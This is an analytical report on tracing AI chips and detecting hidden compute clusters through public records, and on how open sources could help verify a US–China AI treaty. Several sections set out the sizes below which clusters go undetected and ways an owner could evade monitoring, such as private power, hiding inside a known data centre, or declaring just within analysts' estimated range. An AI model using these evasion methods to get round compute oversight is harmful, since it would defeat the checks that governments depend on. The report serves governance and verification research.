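Claims about leading models have more often been misleading than provably false. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The score came from an experimental version adapted for conversation, as Meta noted in small print. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The version Meta released ranked much lower.

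An inflated result can also be a mistake. In September 2024 the start-up founder Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open model, but independent testers couldn't reproduce its scores. His collaborator later acknowledged that a bug in the testing code had raised some of the scores. In both cases outsiders exposed the problem by running the public model. They can't do this with a model that a company keeps private.

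Smugglers, by contrast, try to make their chips look less valuable. The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that the Texas company Hao Global had falsified shipping papers to disguise what it was exporting. Prosecutors alleged that others in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

These cases don't show how common false claims are. Most claims about private models and chip stocks never get an independent test.

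### Why one company may tell two stories

A company seeking investment gains by seeming to be ahead of its competitors. Investors usually can't test an unreleased model or count the chips in a data centre, so the company may be tempted to exaggerate, at least until it lists its shares and faces stricter disclosure rules. But it gains by reporting less to a regulator if a large number of chips suggests that it broke an export rule, or if a training run above a certain size brings extra duties.

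A company might tell investors that it has "access to" the equivalent of 20,000 H100s and tell a regulator that it owns 5,000. Both statements could be true if it also rents 9,000 and has ordered another 6,000. Before calling either statement a lie, an analyst should check each figure's date and unit, and whether it covers chips that the company owns, rents or has ordered. Nvidia's total of 6 million Blackwells, for instance, counted dies rather than chips.

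Universities and local governments can have reasons to exaggerate too. Chips help a laboratory recruit, and one professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises that his laboratory has eight H200s, according to Reuters' *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025). The same article describes a June 2025 tender in Xinjiang for a computing centre with more than 8,000 H200s, many times more than in any known award notice for a Chinese purchase of that chip. The developer may have meant to build it, but an ambitious plan can attract investors and official support even if the chips never arrive. The tender is therefore better evidence of local ambition than of computing power.

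### How analysts guard against false and missing records

Early archiving is the easiest defence against deletion. Scholars of China have long downloaded documents as soon as they find them, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. C4ADS, which saw the amount of public information shrink steadily over five years, gives similar advice about Chinese data in The China Project's *Open-Source Intelligence in Crisis*. A private copy preserves the content, but readers must trust the person who made it. A dated copy in a public archive is better because outsiders can check that the page once existed, and the archive has no stake in the claim.

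Archiving also reveals edits. Brussee and von Carnap describe three local governments in Xinjiang that removed reports containing population data and later reposted them without the sensitive sections. Anyone who saw only the new versions would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

A false record is still false after it has been archived, so analysts also ask how hard a record would have been to fake. In a hypothetical case, an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a company has a large cluster of chips. Suppose 90% of companies with a cluster would advertise for engineers to run it, as would 45% of companies pretending to have one. An advertisement alone would raise the probability to 67%. Suppose also that 30% of companies with a cluster would use the chips as security for a loan, but only 1% of pretenders could persuade a lender to accept chips that didn't exist. A loan record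 alone would raise the probability to about 97%. Loan records are rarer than advertisements but much more informative, because a lender has money at stake.

Reuters and AFP count as one source for the university's October purchase, because both relied on the same notice. AFP's report shows that Reuters read the notice correctly, but it adds no evidence that the chips arrived. The September notice records a second purchase, but it came from the same university, so if the university habitually inflates its purchases, both notices would be affected.

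The strongest test of a story is whether faking it would also require changing records that someone else keeps. If the university had invented its October purchase, its supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan, would have no matching sale in its accounts or tax records. The Blackwell rack in Shanghai passed such a test when Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped a rack with the serial number in the Chinese loan documents. A forger could have copied a real serial number from another machine, but anyone who asked Gigabyte where that machine was could have exposed the forgery.

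Comparing a buyer's records with its supplier's doesn't expose falsification when the supplier is part of the scheme. A smuggler who controls both the exporter and the importer can make their invoices match. Analysts then need a record from an organization with no stake in the scheme, such as a power company or a customs service, but outsiders often can't get one.

### Whether publishing a finding closes its source

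The Xinjiang population reports are the best-documented example of analysts losing a source because of research. Local authorities removed the data after foreign researchers used them as possible evidence of human rights violations. If the Wall Street Journal was right about the think tanks, analysts have also lost access to some databases because of research on AI.

Chip tenders have been more durable. Chinese institutions kept publishing them after Reuters drew attention to them in January 2024. In August 2025 the PLA's air force medical university openly sought eight H200s, and similar notices were still appearing in the autumn of 2026. Closing the records would make it harder for buyers to reach suppliers and for the Chinese government to fight corruption, which it does partly through open procurement. Publicity may still have done harm, because the most sensitive buyers could have stopped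 advertising while the others carried on.

Publishing less detail lowers the risk that officials will remove a source, but it also makes the finding harder to check. CSET left out references to individual PLA requests, which gave officials less help in finding and removing similar records, but outsiders have to trust its reading of documents they can't see. One compromise is to show the originals to a few independent researchers, who can confirm the result without naming the source.

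When analysts keep a finding private, nobody else can correct their mistakes and officials can't act on it. Mark Witzke, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, told The China Project that researchers shouldn't hold back, because someone else will eventually use any data that is open. His argument is stronger for a well-known tender site that many people already search than for an obscure database that only one team has found, since keeping quiet about the database might preserve access to it for years.

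People other than the author also face risks. Researchers whose family or friends live in China are more exposed than their colleagues. In March 2023, the US investigations company Mintz Group reported that Chinese officials had detained five of its staff in Beijing. Closing sources can also hurt the government that closes them. Tessa Baker of CSET warned that without Chinese data, foreigners might rely on hearsay and exaggerate China's technical progress.

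## How small a hidden AI project open sources could detect

A company can delete a tender or register a data centre under another name, but a very large building is much harder to hide. The biggest AI data centres can draw about a gigawatt each, enough for around a million US homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that sites this large are hard to conceal because the chips would overheat without massive cooling equipment outside. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked, reaching one gigawatt took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, which gives neighbours and reporters plenty of time to notice.

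Construction also creates paperwork. Data centres normally need air quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the applications often include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Contractors and grid operators sometimes publish details as well.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers dataset covered 13 US sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the world's AI computing power. The share covered had reached 26% by the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, and 44% by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated it at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

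The share tripled in 13 months as Epoch AI researched more sites, even though the world's stock was growing quickly. Some sites are still missing because Epoch AI deliberately leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and looks for the largest ones first. The 96 sites it covered in late 2026 had an average capacity of about 157 megawatts, based on its totals.

This record is less reassuring about sites whose owners want to hide them. Epoch AI gets most of its leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, so it mainly finds projects that somebody has already mentioned. Permit records are also easier to get in some places than in others. Some large sites have no obvious cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no visible fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, and 30,000 Trainium2s would be about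 20,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

A secret project could also be hidden inside a known data center. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A project using 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of that capacity, and permits and photographs wouldn't reveal it.

### Subtracting the known chips from the total

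*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster from the chips that have not been traced to an owner. It uses Epoch AI's figures of 20.2 million chips produced and 15.7 million, or 78%, traced to an owner. The paper calls these chips, but the figures are in H100-equivalents. The other 4.5 million consist of 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million held by a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

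Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unexplained. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They don't calculate how much of the 4.5 million each kind of record could explain, so their figure of a million is an informed guess.

Even if the guess is right, it excludes very little, because a million H100-equivalents is nearly as much as Colossus 2, the most powerful known AI data centre, has. But a hidden cluster of that size would need almost all the world's unexplained chips to be in one place, so the largest one is likely to be much smaller.

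The limit could also be too low, because a chip with a known owner can still be part of a hidden cluster. A secret government project using 2% of the chips belonging to the five largest US owners would have nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the residual wouldn't change. Smuggling causes a similar problem when the recorded buyer no longer has the chips.

Errors in the production estimate matter even more. If the true total is 10% higher than the estimate, or 22.2 million, the effect on the residual depends on how analysts worked out the owners' holdings.

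| How analysts estimated the owners' holdings | Traced | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, with production of 20.2 million | 15.7 million | 4.5 million |
| Independently of production, so the holdings stay the same | 15.7 million | 6.5 million |
| As a fixed 78% of production, so the holdings rise too | 17.3 million | 4.9 million |

Epoch AI's ownership data combine both approaches, so the real effect would be somewhere in between. In the worse case, if further work explained the same 3.5 million chips as before, 3 million would remain unexplained instead of one million. If chipmakers had instead produced 19.2 million H100-equivalents, 5% less than the estimate, and the holdings stayed the same, the unexplained million would disappear.

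Errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia differs from the company's own totals by 7%, which would be roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents when applied to Nvidia's share of the world's stock. Double counting Oracle's chips changed the residual by about the same amount.

The calculation also omits some hardware. Epoch AI's ownership data begin in 2022 and are weaker before 2023, so they miss older chips that still work. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming chips and ordinary processors, and leave open whether these could support a dangerous project. The limit needs regular updating. If the world's stock grew to 45 million and 5% remained unexplained, the unexplained part would be more than two million.

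### Detection by facility size

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that AI facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately conceals them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Likely |
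| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | Likely in most cases |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | No distinguishing feature |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one study, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller sites.

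Documents become less useful at about the same scale. A small facility employs fewer people and attracts less attention, so there are fewer job postings and news reports to find. There are also many more innocent sites that could be mistaken for one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt site uses about as much electricity as a mid-size business with refrigerators or equipment that runs all night, and the United States has millions of those, so even a very accurate search would mostly produce false alarms.

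Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner who actively hides a site could keep a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. An owner could generate its own electricity, for example, to stay out of the power company's records. They describe their findings on concealment as very uncertain and say the subject needs more research.

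Whether these limits are good enough depends on what a hidden cluster could do. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above a certain size. One sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The table shows how long each cluster would take to reach those thresholds if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

| Cluster in H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
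|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore take too long to break the loosest limit, but it could break the strictest one in about three days. Analysts would probably miss a site a tenth of that size, which could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 in a little over three months. The proposal with the strictest limit would also require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which are far too small to find from outside.

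As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a rule meant to prevent a particular danger has to cover smaller and smaller clusters.

### The estimate that governments could find 98.5% of chips

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, is much more optimistic. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, which the group recommends but does not predict. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but isn't listed as an author, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. With a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000.

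The 98.5% is an estimate of what two cooperating governments could find, so it doesn't contradict the lower figures. Most of the difference comes from the records available. The group assumes that the governments would have the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and could send inspectors. Outside analysts don't have those records and can't inspect sites. Using open sources, Epoch AI has located 46% of the world's AI computing power at particular sites and traced 78% to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten's million unexplained chips imply that further work might raise the 78% to about 95%.

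The project's reasoning is in a supplement on covert projects. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's column on the scenario, credits the modelling to Halstead, one of the authors, and notes that the group was still correcting its supplements in late September. The supplement assumes that the US government carries out the plan competently and that China competently starts diverting chips one year before the agreement begins. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so even if the model is right, the true share has a one in five chance of falling outside it.

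The 1.5% in Alexander's account is close to the top of this range, so it is cautious by the group's own estimates. But it depends heavily on the one-year head start, and smugglers have been moving chips into China for much longer than that. Epoch AI estimates that they had moved 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be 1.4% to 8% of the world's stock. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and China could declare them if it joined an agreement. If it didn't declare them, inspectors using Nvidia's customer records might be able to trace them only to the first buyer.

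The supplement counts a diversion as detected only if there is "unambiguous evidence" of it. The US might strongly suspect a diversion that counts as undetected, so the estimate is not a forecast of how much China could hide without raising any suspicion.

The missing share would also grow beyond 300,000, because the scenario's agreement comes in the late 2020s, when the world would have many more chips than at the end of 2025. The project's median estimate for a covert effort was around 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover it. That is more than Colossus 2 had in late 2026.

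In their summary of a podcast episode on the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly put about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. This figure is hard to check from open sources because they can miss data centres below 100 megawatts, and a 50-megawatt site might still count as large enough to declare.

Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They argue that even if an agreement left 1.5% of the world's computing power hidden, a project using it would need more than a decade to produce a runaway improvement in AI, by which time the official projects should have made the technology safe. Alexander adds that this kind of agreement would become impossible once someone could train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's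 hardware, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

One of the main disagreements in the online discussion of the scenario was how soon that might happen. One reader expected researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely and estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If the first reader is right, finding 98.5% of the chips might still leave enough hidden to build superhuman AI.

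### Research with very few chips

Some useful research needs only about one server, including the work behind roughly half the innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls clusters this small "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all, though he didn't analyse the question in detail. The million unexplained H100-equivalents would be enough for 125,000 clusters of eight.

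The other half needed more. Research that Scher cites also finds that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A hidden group might therefore need a larger, more visible cluster to test its ideas. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power slows this research, so it is unclear how much a small group could achieve before it had to expand.

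The people may be easier to find than the chips. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter for frontier AI. The count ranges from thousands, if it includes only the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company.

Author lists and employment profiles cover many AI specialists, so analysts could watch for those who stop publishing or leave their jobs. If they watched 30,000 researchers and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have to investigate about 300 people with no link to a hidden project. They would also miss people who have never published or kept a public profile.

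Watching researchers also works only as long as AI research depends on them. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, especially if they can run on consumer hardware.

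## Open sources as evidence under a treaty

As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting AI development was in force, so nobody had yet used open sources to check compliance with one. The United States and China had only agreed to talk. Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

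The two governments also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which to share. These reports would cover accidents, not the size of either country's AI program.

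Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Open sources would be little help with monitoring, since no tender or customs record shows whether a person approved a military operation.

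Wider talks have also been slow. UN-backed negotiations on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a plan to keep talking until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

### What the treaty proposals ask of open sources

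Researchers have nevertheless written detailed proposals for verifying an agreement, and most give open sources a small role. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals into 34 categories, none of which is the analysis of published records. Such records matter mainly as inputs to other methods. A 2024 proposal by Wasil and colleagues includes financial intelligence and the detection of illegal chip trading, both of which could draw on customs data and company accounts. Harack and colleagues (2025) propose tracking chip production, keeping a registry of chip locations, and using satellites, interviews and whistleblowers. Open records could help test whether such a registry is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten mainly criticise researchers in this field for not asking at what facility size the methods stop working.

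In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that countries report their chips and let inspectors count them. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. If they are right, supplier accounts and customs data would be more useful under a treaty than building permits. They judge verification of many agreements "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", provided governments have the political will and grant access. Most of their technical methods would first need years of research. Open sources need no new technology, so they would be most useful in the first years of an agreement, before the better methods were ready.

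*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats open-source information as one of several "less robust" supplements to these layers, because its test is whether a method works against a state determined to hide a violation. Open sources would fail that test on their own, since a state can withhold most of the records that are normally published.

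Baker and colleagues also divide the problem into two tasks for inspectors: confirming that declared computing power is used as its owner claims, and ruling out undeclared computing power. Open sources can contribute almost nothing to the first task, because records such as a company's accounts can't show what a chip computed on a given day.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives open-source intelligence its most explicit role and includes the full text of a draft treaty. Each party would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, listing its location, the number and type of chips, and their serial numbers where available, and then update the register at least every 90 days. Open-source intelligence would help find chips missing from the register, alongside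 supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same limit that Koopmanschap and Barten give. For smaller clusters, they rely on each country's own authorities, who can demand sales records and question technicians. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this.

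Scher (2026), who examines how to verify a ban on certain AI research, treats open sources as part of the wider search for unknown offenders. He ranks that search third of eight methods against covert projects, after whistleblowers and the surveillance of known high-risk targets. He expects public records to catch only those who break the rules openly, so he relies on informants, intercepted communications and searches to find hidden state projects.

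### Four uses under an agreement

The least demanding use of open sources is to check whether a state's declaration is complete. If a province has published an award notice for a 5,000-chip computing centre and the register doesn't list one, the state should explain why. The analyst doesn't need to prove that the centre exists, because the state is only being asked a question.

Open-source evidence can prompt an inspection only if it points to a location. A national total can suggest that chips are missing but not where to look, whereas a permit or loan document may contain an address. The evidence must also be strong enough to justify the political consequences of requesting an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which can't refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

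Open records can also support or contradict accusations that governments make themselves. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. His staff had compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before the letter's date, and anyone could have checked when he left. The United States and its allies still invaded Iraq later that month, which shows that disproving an accusation may not stop a government that has other reasons to act.

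The last use is informing the public. Parties to an agreement would probably keep their registers secret. Scher and colleagues mention that the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union put the coordinates of nuclear weapons in a classified annex. Legislators and voters would then have to trust officials about whether each side was complying, including their own. Open sources would be the only evidence they could examine for themselves. The same would be true of small countries without much of an intelligence service.

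### From a discrepancy to a finding

In an invented example, country C joins an agreement like the draft treaty and declares 400,000 H100s as of 31 December. All its chips come from one foreign company, which is listed on a stock exchange and reports $16 billion of data-centre products delivered to C. An analyst assumes that 90% of this was for chips at $24,000 each:

$16 billion × 0.9 ÷ $24,000 = 600,000 chips

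The analyst then tries the assumptions most favourable to C. If only 85% was for chips and each cost $28,000, C still received about 486,000 chips. The declared total of 400,000 is below even this figure, which is enough to justify a flag. If the declared total had fallen within the range, the analyst would have had no discrepancy to raise.

Next, the body that runs the agreement makes a private query. Its staff first check that the two totals cover the same date and products, and that the company's figures are based on where it delivered the goods rather than where it sent the bill. They also ask the company, through its government, for a list of deliveries. The list contains 560,000 serial numbers, which reduces the gap from 200,000 chips to 160,000.

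C offers four explanations, which together account for the whole gap. Each of them needs a different kind of evidence.

| C's explanation | Chips | Evidence that tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies re-exported them | 60,000 | Customs records and registers of the importing countries | All found |
| Delivered but not yet installed | 50,000 | Inspection of the warehouse | 38,000 found |
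| In clusters too small to register | 30,000 | Invoices, and visits to a random sample of buyers | No false invoices in the sample |
| Broken and destroyed | 20,000 | Destruction certificates signed by inspectors | All certified |

Paper records can settle most of this, but C's own warehouse records would prove little, so the body sends inspectors. They check the serial numbers against the delivery list and find that 12,000 chips are missing.

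The body can now find that C failed to account for 12,000 chips. To call this a deliberate violation, it would need evidence that officials knew, such as an order to move the chips or a witness, because a warehouse manager may have sold them without officials knowing. The body also can't conclude that C trained a forbidden model, although 12,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half days.

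C might also have refused to open the warehouse. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a procedural violation, and that other parties could presume the refusal was hiding something worse. This matters because a state hiding chips would often rather look uncooperative than be caught.

The 12,000 missing chips are only 2% of the analyst's original estimate, far less than its margin of error, so company filings could never have revealed them directly. A more careful C could have read the same filings, worked out the analyst's likely range and declared 490,000 chips. That would have raised no flag, even though it is 70,000 fewer than were delivered.

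### Why open sources are only semi-independent

In the example, the first estimate and the delivery list both came from the chip company. If the company had left some sales out of its accounts, it could have left them off the list as well. The best check would be records from the company's suppliers, such as the makers of memory chips, which have different shareholders and are often under a different government.

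Company statements are independent of the country that buys the chips, but not of the country where the company is based. Nvidia is American and depends on the US government for export licences, so Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether it would be as frank about its American customers as about its Chinese ones. One reason to trust its figures is that it faces penalties for false accounts whether or not an arms agreement exists.

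Commercial vendors sell much of the other data, including job postings, customs records and company registers. They can change their methods or stop selling to foreigners, as several Chinese databases did in 2022 and 2023. A vendor that earns most of its income from one government also has a reason not to embarrass it. If a shipment is missing from cleaned records, an analyst who bought them may not be able to tell whether it never took place or the vendor removed it.

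All of this depends on states allowing people to collect and sell the information. Late in 2026, three US government agencies warned companies about new Chinese regulations, saying that companies checking their supply chains could face risks and that some managers and employees might be unable to leave China, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the rules target no particular country and accused Washington of double standards. The warning came from a party to the dispute, but even a small risk of employees being unable to leave could deter a company from asking a Chinese supplier where its servers went.

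An open source can therefore be independent of one party's government and still depend on the other's. Its value as treaty evidence depends on whether the accused state or its accuser could have shaped the record. A finding would be much easier to defend if it rested on one record that the accused could not have altered and another that the accuser could not have.

### An international body or outside analysts

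The strongest argument for an international body with its own analysts is that the analysts could compare open records with confidential declarations, as the IAEA's staff do. Outside groups could calculate that C had received about 600,000 chips, but they wouldn't know that it had declared 400,000 and couldn't demand a delivery list.

Such a body could also persuade countries that have no way of checking another government's intelligence. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty third parties have in verifying results as a weakness of national intelligence activities. Analysts working from tenders and accounts can usually show their evidence, while an intelligence agency can rarely do so without exposing an informant. A team with staff from several countries would also be harder to dismiss as the tool of one of them.

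One argument for leaving the work to governments is that neither the United States nor China is likely to stake its security on someone else's analysts, which is why the draft treaty gives special weight to independent checks by the two countries. Governments can also combine a suspicious tender with intercepted messages or satellite images that they would never share with an international staff. And an international body may be unable to act on what it finds. The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any country can block a decision, and a similar rule would let an accused state block a report about itself.

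Outside groups can publish without permission, and their public disagreements have already exposed mistakes in estimates of chip stocks. But most of the groups that track AI through open records are American, and some receive money from the US government or from people with strong views on AI policy. Chinese officials would have grounds to doubt the groups' neutrality even if every calculation were correct.

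An agreement could combine arrangements. The body would need perhaps a few dozen analysts of its own to compare findings with the confidential register and handle the correspondence that follows, since outsiders can't do that work. These analysts could accept leads from governments, journalists and researchers, as long as they checked each one against the original record. They shouldn't become the only analysts, because nobody outside the body could then tell whether it had ignored a violation for political reasons.

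### Whether open societies would be more exposed

Critics can object that a system built on public records would mostly catch countries that publish them. Suppose country A has a free press and public permit files, and a hidden cluster there has a 50% chance each year of leaving a trace that analysts notice. In country B the chance is 10%. After three years, analysts would have noticed about 88% of A's clusters and 27% of B's. If both governments know this, B has much less reason to comply than A.

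The usual reply is that A is already exposed, because B's intelligence services can read A's newspapers and permit files with or without an agreement. An agreement would give A a register and inspections in B, where it previously had little to read. Negotiators could also compensate for the difference by allowing more inspections in countries with fewer public records, although B would have to accept that.

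Openness also benefits a state that keeps its promises. If outsiders would probably have noticed a hidden cluster in A, their failure to find one is fairly good evidence that A has none, but B can't offer the same reassurance even if it is honest.

This reply doesn't deal with false alarms. If one record in 100,000 looks suspicious by accident, and A publishes ten times as many records as B, A will have to answer ten times as many mistaken queries. The body could limit the problem by choosing which discrepancies to pursue based on the number of chips involved, rather than the number of documents or news articles.

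US companies also conceal data-centre projects, as Google did in Texas, so the difference in openness between democracies and other states is not clear-cut. Filings reveal much about the Nvidia chips that go to China but very little about Huawei's chips. A treaty that relied on filings would therefore become less balanced as Chinese companies switched to domestic chips.

### The damage from false accusations

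Open-source analysts can be badly wrong about a rival's weapons. In 2011 a Georgetown University team led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, used mainly Chinese open sources to study the tunnels that protect China's missiles. The team suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most outside estimates were in the hundreds. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the figure traced back to an unreliable internet post from 1995. No agreement was in place for the claim to damage, but under a treaty on AI, a similar claim about hidden chips could give a government an excuse to withdraw.

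Even a careful system would make such mistakes regularly. If analysts wrongly flag 5% of accurate declarations each year, and errors are independent from year to year, an honest country has a 40% chance of at least one false flag within ten years. With 50 honest members, the body would send two or three mistaken queries a year.

Most of these would do little harm if the first step were private and officials treated it as routine. Country C could have explained its re-exported chips without the press finding out. The agreement could also require the body to have two records of different origin before it asks for an inspection, and to tell members when it withdraws a suspicion.

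None of this would bind journalists, who may publish the same discrepancy before the state has had time to answer. An agreement can only make clear that a press report has no legal effect until the body has checked it. Governments could also pass a weak or invented claim to a friendly think tank and then cite its report as independent evidence. No one would notice unless analysts revealed where they got their documents, at least to the body.

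Suspicion of this kind is already a problem in the US–China talks. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap" (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). They might see repeated queries based on American research as a trap too, and suspect that the inspections were a way to spy on their data centres. But a rule that nobody may raise a suspicion without proof would make projects easier to hide, so the risk of false accusations is a reason to start with questions rather than to ignore the records.

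### Duties to keep publishing

Officials have already withdrawn records that foreign researchers found useful, and an agreement would give them a stronger motive, because a tender that embarrasses a university today could become evidence against the state. An agreement could also reduce publication without anyone meaning to hide a violation. Scher's list of methods includes reviewing some research before publication, and the research ban would make certain papers illegal. Analysts could no longer treat a sudden lack of papers as suspicious, because compliance would also cause one.

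A treaty could require states to keep publishing certain records, listed by name. Suitable records include monthly trade statistics for servers and processors, award notices for computing equipment above a set value, and chipmakers' revenue by country of delivery. The treaty would need to set a publication date, format and minimum level of detail for each record. Otherwise a state could comply by publishing a single annual total. States would also give copies to the international body, so that it could easily detect later deletions or edits. If a record didn't appear on time, the body could ask the state about the missed deadline without having to guess what the record contained.

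The SALT I arms control agreement of 1972 offers a partial precedent. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's "national technical means" of monitoring, mainly satellites and other sensors. It also banned deliberate concealment that impeded this monitoring. The draft treaty would similarly forbid parties to conceal chips or move them to evade registration.

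These bans would give little protection to published records. They cover monitoring by governments, not by journalists or university researchers. SALT I also stated that the ban on concealment didn't require any change to existing construction practices, so a state that had always been secretive could remain so. A ministry that deleted an old tender could call the deletion routine website maintenance. To protect open sources, an agreement would have to explicitly bar parties from removing the listed records or blocking foreign readers from them.

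START I came closer to a duty to publish. When either side tested a long-range missile, it had to broadcast the missile's flight measurements, generally without encryption, and give the other side the recordings. Otherwise, either side could have encrypted the data and hidden evidence of the missile's performance from the other. The two governments accepted the rule because it applied equally to both, covered a specific kind of data and was easy to check, since each could tell whether it was receiving a readable signal.

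The AI records would be harder to protect in this way. A readable tender can still be false, and a state could publish every listed record on time while buying its chips through a company that the list didn't cover. The duty would work best for records that a state also needs for its own purposes, such as customs data, because falsifying them would interfere with collecting taxes. Military procurement would be the hardest case, since governments would almost certainly insist on an exemption. Private companies would also object to disclosing sales that their competitors could study. Huawei, for instance, would have to publish figures that it has never given to anyone outside China and may have shared with few people inside it.
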